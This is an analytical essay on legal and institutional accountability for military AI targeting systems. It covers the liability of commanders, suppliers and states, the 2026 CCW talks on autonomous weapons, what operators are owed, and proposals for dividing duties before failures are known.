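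Commanders can still be guilty of their own crimes. Suppose engineers tell a commander that a classifier mistakes snow-covered buses for missile launchers, and the commander then sends an autonomous weapon with that classifier into a snowy town without extra safeguards. A prosecutor could rely on what the commander knew and would not need to find a guilty subordinate. At the ICC, the prosecutor would probably still have to show that the commander knew the weapon would hit civilians, not merely that it might.

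A commander may be almost certain that at least one of 5,000 strikes will hit an unlawful target, yet have good reason to expect any given strike to hit a lawful one. Because courts usually judge attacks individually, that near-certainty is unlikely to prove a war crime, but it is a strong reason to require more checks.

In March 2026, diplomats in Geneva were considering a draft that ruled out transferring responsibility to machines. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, welcomed this but argued that accountability also requires meaningful human control. The rule would stop a commander from blaming the software for a strike, but it wouldn't identify which person should answer for it.

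### The supplier

An army and its supplier can divide their duties by contract. After Minab, Palantir said it was not responsible for the data in Maven. But a contract binds only its parties, so it can't by itself settle what a supplier owes to the people killed in a strike.

American law gives military suppliers further protection. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards against the water pressure. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

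- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment met them;
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

An AI supplier may struggle to meet the first condition. If the Pentagon buys a commercial model within 30 days of its release, it may have approved the product without approving a precise design. Engineers also don't specify each connection in a neural network.

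The third condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose faults but much less reason to look for them. If a supplier's engineers have seen the software swap two sets of coordinates, the supplier must report the fault to keep the defence, but it has no known danger to report if it never ran an affordable test that could have revealed the fault.

Suppliers may also be protected from claims over harm that happened in combat. Families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had worked on the Aegis system. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected their claims. American law bars claims against the government over combat activities, and the court extended this protection to the companies. Other courts have since disagreed about how far the protection goes.

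Walker-Munro and Assaad want suppliers to test systems in every proposed operating environment, disclose all possible safety problems and remain potentially liable after delivery. They accept that such a regime may allow a "state of the art" defence for defects that no reasonably practicable test could have found at the time. This defence could excuse a supplier whose classifier fails only on a camouflage pattern that didn't exist at the time, but it shouldn't excuse one that skipped a few days of winter testing.

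### Anthropic's limits on military use

A supplier can also refuse to let an army use its product for certain purposes. In early 2026 Anthropic would not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk.

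Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

The Pentagon argued that the government, not a company, should decide how to use lawful military tools. It also said it did not intend to use Claude in either of the ways Anthropic had ruled out. There is a good democratic case for its position, since voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. A commander also needs to know that a supplier won't withdraw a system during an operation.

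Anthropic argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A supplier may know more than its customer about how often its model fails, and if it limits use instead of only giving a warning, the customer can't choose to accept the risk. But the supplier may know little about what the military would use instead. Whether a ban protects or endangers civilians could depend on whether the banned weapon is less or more accurate than the alternatives.

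Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the use of Claude for decision support at Minab, because people approved the strike. An army could follow both of Anthropic's limits and still rush its target reviews.

### The state

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out many of the rules on attacks. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

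States generally understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A headquarters that is short of time because it approved too many targets has a weaker excuse than one under attack.

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States also reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers can ask how the army tested a system and where the evidence is weak, even if nobody has yet discovered a particular failure. They can also limit their approval to the conditions in which the army has tested the system.

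It is less clear when decision-support software needs such a review. Software that determines which buildings a force attacks may be part of its method of warfare, even though an army could describe it as an office tool. It is also unclear when an update requires another review, because the article has no threshold for how much a system must change before it counts as new. An army could reasonably require one when an update changes which targets the software recommends, but not when it only changes the colour of a menu.

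A state can be responsible for a wrongful act even if no individual is guilty. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission published in 2001, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of a state's armed forces is attributable to the state, even if they exceed their orders. A responsible state must stop any continuing violation and make full reparation, which can include compensation.

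This avoids having to find one person who knew everything. At Minab, an analyst's 2019 remarks about the site reportedly never reached the commanders. That may help a commander's defence, but the state can less easily claim ignorance because its own analyst had recorded the information.

A state isn't responsible for every death from an unknown failure. Suppose the army in Clarke's case had tested the software well, Clarke had checked a map, and no other feasible check would have revealed the clinic. The state may then have met its duty to verify the target, even though patients died. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake excuses a state that has attacked civilians.

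A state can also pay without accepting responsibility. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to families of those killed on Flight 655 but did not admit legal liability. Such payments can help families even when lawyers disagree about who was at fault.

### American and British policy

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in its 2023 version, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, but people who authorise or operate the weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive also calls for realistic testing, adequate training and controls that operators can readily understand.

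Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this approval for urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review. Because the directive is policy rather than statute, Hegseth's monthly board might be able to waive some of the directive's other requirements.

The directive covers weapon systems and does not clearly apply to software that only recommends targets. British policy is broader. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Its 2024 rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, apply to military AI more generally. They require teams to assign responsibility, manage risks throughout a system's life and ensure that users understand the system well enough for their role.

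These policies give personnel more specific instructions than treaties do. But words such as "appropriate" leave difficult choices to commanders, and breaching a policy is not necessarily a crime. An army could limit reviews to 90 seconds and still claim to preserve human judgement under either policy, unless someone had to show that reviewers could find mistakes in that time.

### The November 2026 conference

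States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In early September 2026, an expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument, including human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that can't comply with the law of war.

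The United States, Russia and some other states weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer mentioned design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. These are the subjects on which operators most need information about unknown failures. But the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the text still required people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

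The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November. According to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time. Because the CCW works by consensus, any of its 128 parties could block them.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft mandate changed on the last night. At about 2 a.m., the mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the other phrase was gone. Løvold supports a treaty and regards the result as a failure.

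The conference gave the expert group two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal force. A News reports that the group could still recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The American position had already been apparent in March. The US delegation refused the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that favours stricter limits. The main positions during the year were:

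| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law applies fully, and each state should decide how people control its weapons |
| United States | Opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules |
| Israel | Opposed binding rules within a short time |
| Turkey | Opposed using the expert group's work as a basis for a binding treaty |
| China | Supported developing rules, under a mandate acceptable to all |
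| Britain | Wanted the work to stay in the CCW, under a mandate with broad support |
| Austria | Wanted negotiations on a binding protocol |

The British and Chinese statements date from September and don't show how either country responded to every draft in November.

### Whether the talks cover decision support

Software that can only recommend targets appears to fall outside the talks. The September text describes lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. That would exclude Maven in the way American forces reportedly used it at Minab.

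Before the report's adoption, the chair, In den Bosch, explained that whether the working description covered a system depended on what the system could do, not on its main function or the purpose of its design. By that reading, a weapon that can attack without approval could be covered even if its crew normally uses it to recommend targets. This explanation, recorded in a United Nations transcript, is the chair's understanding, and states could change the description.

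He also distinguished a specific group of targets that personnel have identified, such as a particular tank formation, from a general class, such as tanks, within which the weapon selects its targets. The Russian drone that killed three civilians at a Ukrainian petrol station might therefore fall within the description, because a person had reportedly chosen gas tanks as the type of target. This depends on whether that person had also chosen which gas tanks to attack.

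### Whether existing law is enough

Russia argued in September that existing law covers weapons with AI and that nobody had made a convincing case for new restrictions. It added that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. This position has some force, because directing an attack at a school is already illegal, and the duty to verify a target still applies when software recommends it. A new treaty could also prohibit a system that later proves more accurate than the people it would replace.

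Supporters of new rules reply that general duties leave too much room for disagreement. Austria wants legal clarity so that states don't adopt different interpretations. A rule that requires "feasible" checks doesn't specify how many trials a classifier needs or when an update requires further trials, so two armies could test the same weapon very differently and both claim to comply.

Both sides have a point, because existing law regulates conduct better than it assigns individual liability. It prohibits the attack, but the operator can escape liability if she made an honest mistake, and the commander can escape it if there was no underlying crime. Lawmakers could fill part of this gap by punishing reckless or negligent use of such systems. But an offence that applied only to the person who approved the strike could punish Baker and not the officer who gave her 90 seconds.

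Even a binding protocol based on the September text might do little about a case like Minab, because it would cover autonomous weapons but not software that only recommends targets. States would still have to either decide how much checking Article 57 requires for a recommendation or write separate rules for decision-support software.

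## What personnel are owed

The law of war mostly restricts what members of the armed forces may do, and contains much less about what they can demand from the people who give them a machine and order them to use it.

Personnel can demand protection from unnecessary dangers even though they have agreed to risk their lives. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, calls this commitment "unlimited liability". But the legal scholar Saira Mohamed argues in *Politicians Love to Praise the Troops* that although war necessarily threatens soldiers' lives, not every threat to them is necessary. Hundreds of American service members have died over the past two decades in vehicle rollovers, ship collisions and other accidents outside combat. Accepting the danger of enemy fire does not mean agreeing to use software with a fault that its engineers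 knew about and did not disclose.

### Four meanings of "a right"

In 1913 the American legal scholar Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld pointed out that lawyers used the word "right" for four different things:

| Kind of right | What the holder has | Position of the other party | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone else must do something for the holder | A duty | The British state must pay a wounded soldier who qualifies for compensation |
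| Liberty | The holder does no wrong by acting | No claim that the holder refrain | An operator may open a separate map before approving a strike if no order forbids it |
| Power | The holder can change someone's legal position | A liability to that change | An officer's order gives a subordinate a new duty |
| Immunity | Someone else can't change the holder's legal position | No power to change it | An enemy state can't make a captured soldier a criminal for killing lawfully in battle |

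An entitlement, such as training or redress, is a claim, while a decision right is mainly a power to change other people's duties. For example, when an operator with the authority to abort a strike does so, the launch crew then has a duty to hold fire.

People who confuse these rights may have less protection than they think. Baker, the operator with 90 seconds to approve a strike, was at liberty to open her map. But she had no claim to the five minutes she needed, because nobody had a duty to give her that time.

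A claim is worth little unless a particular person or body has the matching duty. Suppose a policy gives operators "a right to know the system's error rates" but doesn't name anyone who must provide them. The supplier may assume the army's trainers will pass the figures on, while the trainers assume the figures are in the supplier's manual. The operator then never gets them, and nobody has clearly broken the policy. Similarly, Patriot's test results never reached operator training.

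### Knowing the machine's tested limits

The American and British policies already described call for understandable controls and informed users. *The Profession of Arms* goes further, arguing that operators and commanders must understand what data a system used and what assumptions it applied. None of these documents clearly entitles an individual operator to see the test results.

Two airliner crashes that killed 346 people show the danger of withholding such information. Boeing had fitted its 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. A 2025 paper by Shannon Beers, which HQDA G-1 & JSOU summarise, argues that Boeing deliberately left MCAS out of the flight manuals. When the sensor gave false readings, pilots had to counteract a system that nobody had told them about.

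Armies have a better reason for secrecy than Boeing did. If every crew knows which paint pattern fools a classifier, the enemy may learn it from a prisoner or a stolen manual. But a warning can often protect people without describing the pattern, such as an instruction to check every vehicle by eye near a certain front line. If even that would reveal too much, the commander could restrict the system's use without explaining why.

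Operators also benefit from knowing which conditions have not been tested. A crew that learns its classifier passed 300 trials, all in summer, has reason to be careful in snow even though no one has found a fault. A right to know every failure mode would be impossible to satisfy, but the army can always tell a crew which conditions the trials covered.

### Training with and without the machine

In a 2025 thesis, also summarised by HQDA G-1 & JSOU, Michael Brode argues that operators need comprehensive training both with and without automation, so that they know when to override a system and can keep working if it fails. *The Profession of Arms* adds that training should deliberately include plausible but flawed recommendations. It gives the example of Australian artillery, where computers produce the firing data but soldiers must check it by hand against maps and safety limits before firing.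 Soldiers who no longer practise the manual method can't do this check.

Such training takes time. CNA's *Addressing AI's Operational Challenges*, a 2021 review of US Navy planning, predicted that teaming would require near-constant training. It also found that the navy's strategies paid too little attention to the people in these teams. If 20 analysts received a new model every month, and each spent one day learning it and another practising without it, the training would take 480 working days a year, about the time of two full-time analysts.

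That is a small burden for a headquarters in peacetime, but a brigade that has just lost most of its drone operators may have to send replacements after a few days of training. Delay could kill soldiers whom the replacements would have protected. Urgent need is therefore a good reason to shorten training, but a weaker reason to give a new operator every task at once. Someone who has never worked without the software could begin with reconnaissance before reviewing strikes near homes.

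CNA also expected that junior personnel might increasingly take "direction" from machines instead of officers. If so, they need this training at least as much as their commanders do.

### Declining a recommendation without penalty

To reject a machine's recommendation safely, an operator needs two of the rights Hohfeld described: a power to stop the action and an immunity from punishment for using that power. *The Profession of Arms* reports that NATO's and the Pentagon's AI principles both require that people be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This requirement covers the technical means of stopping the system, but it doesn't prevent a commander from giving an operator a poor performance report for stopping it too often.

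Software has no authority to give orders, so an operator who rejects its recommendation is not disobeying anyone unless a commander has ordered the operator to follow it.

Complete protection would also be dangerous. An operator who lets a real missile through because of a vague doubt may cause many deaths, and a lazy reviewer could reject every difficult target. Even sensible refusals take time to resolve. Suppose ten of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers decline eight of those along with 42 sound ones. If a second reviewer spends 50 minutes on each refusal, the army uses about 42 hours of work to prevent eight wrong strikes.

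Letting reviewers decline targets seems worth it when the targets are buildings, but commanders can reasonably limit that power when missiles are incoming. A workable rule would protect reviewers who decline honestly and give a reason, even if the target turns out to be real. The harder problem is proving a hidden penalty, because a commander who dislikes refusals can stop giving those reviewers good posts.

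### Refusing an unlawful order

Members of the armed forces must obey lawful orders, but they must refuse manifestly unlawful ones, meaning orders that are obviously illegal. In 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley said he had been following orders, but a court martial convicted him of murder because anyone of ordinary sense would have known that such an order was illegal.

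Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, obeying an order excuses a war crime only if the person was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. American military law presumes an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, so a subordinate who disobeys takes the risk of being wrong.

These rules suit cases in which the subordinate can see the victims. They are much less useful to an operator whose screen shows an ammunition depot when the building is a clinic. The order to attack looks lawful because the mistake is in a database record she can't see. If she obeys in good faith, the law will probably excuse her, but the rules won't have protected the patients.

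She also cannot safely refuse on a hunch. Suppose one target in 100 is wrong and she cannot tell which. If she picks one and refuses to attack it, there is a 99% chance that she is disobeying a lawful order. She needs a way to ask for another check before she has to choose whether to obey. She can request a ten-minute pause, and an officer can grant it, without accusing anyone of a crime or admitting that the order was illegal.

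### Keeping the records

After a wrong strike, an operator may need to prove what was on the screen. *The Profession of Arms* calls for logs that investigators can audit, and existing law partly supports an operator's claim to see them. In an American court-martial, for example, the defence and the prosecution have an equal opportunity to obtain evidence.

But that rule is little help if nobody kept the evidence. An army that replaces its model every month may no longer have the version that made the mistake. To reconstruct Baker's decision, investigators would need that version, the data it received, the display she saw, the settings in use and the planning document that set her time limit.

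The claim therefore needs a duty to preserve these things automatically, because an operator may not learn of the mistake until months later. Someone other than the commander under investigation should control the copies.

Secrecy is again the most serious difficulty. A full record could reveal an intelligence source or a weakness in the software. American military courts can replace some classified documents with summaries, but a summary may omit an important detail, such as a warning that appeared on another person's screen. A lawyer with a security clearance could compare the summary with the original. If the government still can't release enough for a fair defence, it should not punish the operator based on records she can't challenge.

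### Compensation in Britain

The UK Supreme Court's *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013) concerned, among other things, the kind of mistake that target-identification systems are supposed to prevent. In March 2003 a British tank commander near Basra saw hot spots through his thermal sights and mistook men on top of another British tank for people near a bunker. He was disorientated and didn't know which way he was firing. His shells killed two soldiers and injured others.

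Two of the survivors and the widow of one of the dead men sued the Ministry of Defence. They argued that it should have fitted the tanks with equipment to identify friendly vehicles and show crews where they were aiming. They also said soldiers had received too little training in recognising vehicles, but they did not criticise the men who fired.

The ministry asked the courts to dismiss the claims under combat immunity, a doctrine that frees the armed forces from any duty of care during active operations against an enemy. Despite its name, it works largely as one of Hohfeld's liberties, because soldiers have no claim to reasonable care while it applies. Four of the seven justices refused to extend it to decisions about equipment and training made well before the fighting. Lord Hope wrote that at that stage "there is time to think things through". The ruling allowed the claims to go to trial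 but did not find that the ministry had been negligent.

The court also let relatives of soldiers killed in lightly armoured Land Rovers pursue claims under the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights. It held that the convention could protect British soldiers serving abroad.

If the ruling were applied to AI, a decision to skip winter tests would be easier to challenge than a commander's choice to switch on automatic mode under attack. That is sensible, since the officials responsible for testing had more time to find the fault. But courts may find it hard to keep the two kinds of decision apart. Lord Mance, who wrote separately, noted allegations that an officer had known where the other tanks were and had not passed this on. A trial about missing equipment could therefore become a trial about decisions in battle. Lord Hope also warned against making forces prepare for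 operations under the threat of litigation.

The Ministry of Defence's *Better combat compensation* (2016) proposed paying people injured in combat, and the families of those killed, as much as a court would award. In return, the government intended to put combat immunity into law, citing warnings about the "judicialisation of war" (Ministry of Defence). In *Combat Immunity and Enhanced Compensation Consultation Response*, Mallory, Musa and Shiner welcomed the compensation but objected that the ministry would also escape liability for mistakes in planning and preparation. The government dropped the scheme after the 2019 election.

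No-fault payments suit unknown failures better than lawsuits do. If reasonable care would not have revealed a defect, a negligence claim fails, but the injured soldier still needs money. The Armed Forces Compensation Scheme already pays without proof of fault, though often less than a court would. Moral injury is harder to compensate this way because it is not a recognised diagnosis in its own right. Without a court case, the family may also never learn what went wrong. The University of Manchester argues that court cases can help victims find out the truth and obtain guarantees that the harm won't happen again.

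British soldiers can also sue over ordinary accidents. Solicitors Journal's *ZZZ v Ministry of Defence* reports that in 2026 the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling for an 18-year-old rifleman who suffered a brain injury when he fell over a low balustrade in his barracks. The ministry has taken the case to the UK Supreme Court (2026).

### Compensation in the United States

An American in the rifleman's position would probably have no case. In 1946 Congress allowed people to sue the federal government for negligence, with an exception for combat activities in wartime. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court added a much broader exception for injuries that arise from activity "incident to service".

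The court has since settled on three justifications for the Feres doctrine: the relationship between the government and its forces is distinctively federal, service members already receive disability and death benefits, and lawsuits could draw judges into sensitive military affairs and weaken discipline. The last is the strongest, because a court that asked whether a commander should have trusted Maven would have to examine how the commander planned the strike.

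It is much less convincing for a traffic accident. In 2021 a government employee distracted by her phone hit and killed Air Force Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck as he rode his motorcycle home for lunch. The courts dismissed his widow's claim. When the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in *Beck v. United States*, Justice Sotomayor (2025) called Feres hard to justify but left it to Congress to change. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, as he had in an earlier case, where he urged the court to "fix the mess that we have made" (Thomas, 2025). Lyskawa (2026) reports in *Service Members Can't Sue Gov't Over Red Hill Fuel Leak* that a federal judge in Hawaii "reluctantly" dismissed service members' claims over leaks from a navy fuel store in May 2026.

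Congress has made one narrow exception to the Feres doctrine. Since 2020, service members have been able to seek payment from the Pentagon for medical malpractice, though not through an ordinary lawsuit. The Army has received 351 claims, denied 160, and settled or begun to settle 45, according to Military Times' *Bipartisan bill would let service members sue US military for sexual assault* (2026). Scacchi and Levine (2026), in *Policymaking from the bench has harmed servicemembers for more than 75 years*, put the approval rate across the services at 3% for 2020 to 2024. They write for a group campaigning against Feres, and their figure covers a different period and more services than the Army's figures. The bill Military Times describes would create another exception, for negligence over sexual assault and harassment. Neither exception covers an injury from a faulty targeting system.

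A soldier may have a better chance suing the supplier. In April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Winston Hencely could sue Fluor, a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, whose employee had wounded him in a suicide bombing. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. troops may sue military contractors for their injuries, Supreme Court rules* (2026) reports that the dissenting justices thought such suits interfered with the federal government's exclusive authority over war. The Court did not decide whether Fluor was liable, and Task & Purpose's *Military contractors no longer have ‘immunity’ to lawsuits brought by troops* notes that the success of such suits will depend on each state's law.

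Suppose a targeting system mistakes an American patrol for an enemy one, and the strike wounds a soldier. Feres bars her from suing the Pentagon, even if its officials skipped an affordable test. She may be able to sue the supplier over a design choice that the Pentagon left to it, but the U.S. Supreme Court still protects a contractor when the government directed the conduct at issue. If officials told the supplier to leave out a safeguard, the contractor defence would probably protect the supplier. She would then have only her benefits, even though people deliberately took the risk that injured her.

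### Data about the operator

A teaming system can record its operator as well as its targets. Cameras can track where the operator looks, sensors can measure heart rate, and software can log how quickly the operator responds and how often they override the system. A supervisor could use this data to relieve someone who is exhausted, or to decide whom to promote.

General privacy laws give military personnel limited protection. The European Union's AI Act bans most systems that infer workers' emotions, but does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. British data protection law covers the Ministry of Defence and treats health data as especially sensitive, but the ministry can set aside many of the law's provisions when national security or defence requires it.

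The US laws on personal records, health privacy and experiments were not written for human-machine teams. The Privacy Act lets people see and correct many federal records about themselves, with exceptions for classified material. The main health privacy rules apply to health-care providers and insurers, so they may not cover stress readings from a weapon console. They also allow military doctors to give commanders information about fitness for duty. The Pentagon generally needs a person's informed consent to experiment on them, but it may not need consent to take the measurements an experiment would take if they are a routine part of operating a weapon.

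Inaccurate readings are another reason for caution. Suppose 20 of 200 operators are exhausted, and a monitor detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 18 exhausted operators and 18 rested ones. A supervisor could reasonably offer all 36 a break, but it would be unfair to record them all as unfit.

Monitoring can also conflict with the claim to keep records. Eye-tracking data might show that Baker looked for the map and ran out of time, or that Adams spent his 50 minutes looking at his phone. Operators who expect this data to be used against them may try to avoid the sensors, which would make the data less useful for preventing accidents.

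American forces already handle a similar problem after aircraft accidents. Safety investigators can promise some witnesses confidentiality, and the military then can't use their statements to discipline them. A separate legal investigation gathers its own evidence. An army could treat operators' stress and attention data similarly, using them for rest and training but barring their use in promotion decisions. It is harder to decide whether a court martial should have access to the data, because they may help the defense in one case and the prosecution in another.

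## Proposals for dividing duties before the failures are known

It is difficult to decide who should have the duty to give operators test results, training and records when nobody yet knows how a machine will fail. Five proposals from 2025 and 2026 divide the duties in different ways, and four questions help to compare them:

- Who can discover the failure?
- Who can stop it?
- Who bears the cost?
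- Does the arrangement still work if the failure is new?

No published account shows an armed force adopting any of the five proposals in full or testing one with its own troops. Each is supported mostly by argument, and to a small extent by related experiments.

### Operators as handlers

Wood proposes that soldiers treat an opaque AI system as a handler treats a military dog. The handler can't see into the dog's mind, but has trained beside it for long enough to sense when it may misbehave. Operators would gain similar familiarity by staying with a system through four stages:

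1. **Design:** engineers choose features, such as readable explanations, that may help handlers understand the system.
2. **Training:** handlers learn what data the engineers use and which mistakes the system makes. They also try to trick or break it.
3. **Deployment:** an officer gives the handler a task to carry out with the system. The handler judges whether using it there would be lawful, and halts the strike if not.
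4. **Troubleshooting:** handlers help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

Handlers would therefore discover failures mainly by provoking them before deployment. Someone who spent a week trying to fool an image classifier might well think of showing it a bus in snow. If 200 crews used the same classifier, one handler's discovery could protect them all. But all 200 copies would also have the fault, and Wood warns that networked systems can spread a failure in a way that dogs can't.

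The comparison with dogs is weaker for warning signs. A frightened dog may growl or freeze, but the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado saw only a clear symbol for a missile. Wood accepts that handlers would need to watch for different signs in a machine, and hopes that "gut feelings" formed during training would give them a quick check. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, cite an experiment with human-robot teams in urban search and rescue that gives some reason for doubt. Exercises in which people and robots learned from each other improved people's understanding of their robot partners, but did not necessarily improve the team's results.

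Familiarity with a system helps with new failures, because a handler who has watched it fail in unfamiliar surroundings has reason to hold it back in a new place, even without knowing what the fault will be. But an update can make that experience misleading, as it did for the players in the compatibility experiment. Wood also argues that an army can't simply buy an AI system and expect to use it well, just as a new owner can't expect a trained dog to obey. An army that fields commercial models within 30 days of release comes close to doing this. Its soldiers could still help adjust and test such a model, but they would have missed most of its training.

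Wood would make the handler responsible for what the system does. Investigators would then know whom to hold responsible, but this is unfair if the handler objected to an update and a superior installed it anyway. Wood would give handlers only a broad say over retraining, not a veto. He calls his account a "sketch" and leaves the institutional problems to later work.

### Integrators between developers and users

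Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht argue in *Integrators at War* (2025) that discussions of military AI overlook integrators, the people who fit a system into an existing organisation. After a failure, investigators tend to blame the design or the user, although the cause may have been a misunderstanding between designer and user.

Müller and colleagues give an example from 1942, when American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway and arranged a false broadcast about a water shortage there. The Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues think better training in how to use the code, for example in changing the codewords for places, would have made the trick harder.

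Before the software exists, integrators find out what users need, tell them what is feasible, and give developers the background to build it. They then connect the finished system to other sources of information, train its users, and plan for updates and emergency shutdowns. Müller and colleagues divide these responsibilities into ten "pillars", including data handling, documentation, feedback and emergency response.

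The Minab case suggests why the role could matter in targeting. An integrator could have learned of the analyst's unconnected note and the misplaced reliance on Maven by asking where such notes went and what users thought Maven was checking. This would not have required finding any fault in the software. An integrator would be less likely to discover that a neural network fails on one camouflage pattern.

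Stopping a failure is harder, because integrators are often junior to the people they advise. Senior users can overrule integrators or dismiss those who work under contract, which gives integrators a reason to keep quiet. Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory training for integrators, required discussions with users, and minimum standards for the job. These measures would make integrators harder to ignore, but wouldn't give them the authority to withdraw a system.

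Drawing on their own experience, Müller and colleagues also rate how well each group handles the ten pillars. On emergency response, they put both developers and integrators in the lowest category, able to deal only with very simple situations. This is a serious weakness when failures are new, and an army that made integrators responsible without correcting it might only change who is blamed.

The proposal concerns decisions about whether to go to war, and nobody can rerun history to check advice on those. It may suit targeting better, since an army can often establish afterwards whether a building was a school. Parts of the role already exist. Müller and colleagues write that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office appears to lead this work in the American military. They say people have tried the pillars in industry, research and teaching, but report no military trial.

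### Annett and Giordano's levels of involvement

Elise Annett and James Giordano work at the National Defense University in Washington. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, match the human role to the machine's freedom of action:

| Level | What the machine does | What people do | Main risk | What they must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data and recommends | Decide directly | Overconfidence in the output | Active checking |
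| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts | Decide, with some reliance on the machine | Fewer options considered | Questions about its assumptions |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Watch and intervene | Passive monitoring | Fixed points for intervention and review |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within set missions | Design and authorise | Responsibility spread too widely | Built-in ethical limits and accountability |
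| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself in complex surroundings | Oversee strategy from a distance | Unclear responsibility, escalation | Testing before use and limits in doctrine |

They argue that risk rises when people become less engaged, and that greater autonomy isn't dangerous in itself. An alert supervisor at level 3 may be safer than an analyst at level 1 who accepts every recommendation.

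The table can be used to check whether a job fits the time allowed for it. Baker worked with a level 2 system, so she was supposed to question its assumptions. With 90 seconds to approve a strike, she could do little more than watch for something odd, which is closer to level 3. Her headquarters should have added fixed reviews or given her more time.

Operators at the lower levels can discover a failure by questioning what they see, but at the higher levels discovery depends mostly on tests before deployment. In the first part of their essay, Annett and Giordano add that an army may learn about the results of its strikes through the same data systems that recommended them. If a classifier mistook a bus for a missile launcher and then labelled the wreck a destroyed launcher, the army's records would show a success. Annett and Giordano want continuous checks against conditions on the ground,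 but recognise that these take up some of the time the machine saves, so commanders will be tempted to skip them.

It is less clear who can stop a failure at the higher levels. Annett and Giordano define meaningful involvement as the ability to understand, allow, challenge or override the machine, either at the point of decision "or through upstream design authority". An army could meet that definition by setting rules months earlier, even if nobody could halt the attack. Designers can't write a rule against a fault they haven't imagined, though they can restrict where the machine operates.

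Annett and Giordano warn that responsibility can spread among designers, commanders and operators, but their remedy of built-in accountability doesn't determine which of these people should answer for a particular strike.

### Synthesized command and control

Annett and Giordano's fuller remedy is "synthesized command and control" (SYNTHComm). In their May 2026 Breaking Defense article, *Synthesized Command & Control*, they argue that approving only the final strike comes too late, because software has already positioned forces and ranked targets, but that approving every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. They want commanders to put their choices into the software beforehand, as limits and weightings that affect everything it does.

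They describe the idea with a spectrum, much like the one on an audio equaliser. The low end contains things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent. The high end contains quick reactions, such as switching to a target that has just appeared. If A(f) is the machine's activity at each frequency and W(f) is the weight that people give it, the resulting behaviour is:

S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

A commander might set W close to 1 for the slow part, so that the machine keeps to its mission. For quick changes of target, the commander might set it to 0.2 near a town and 0.9 in open desert.

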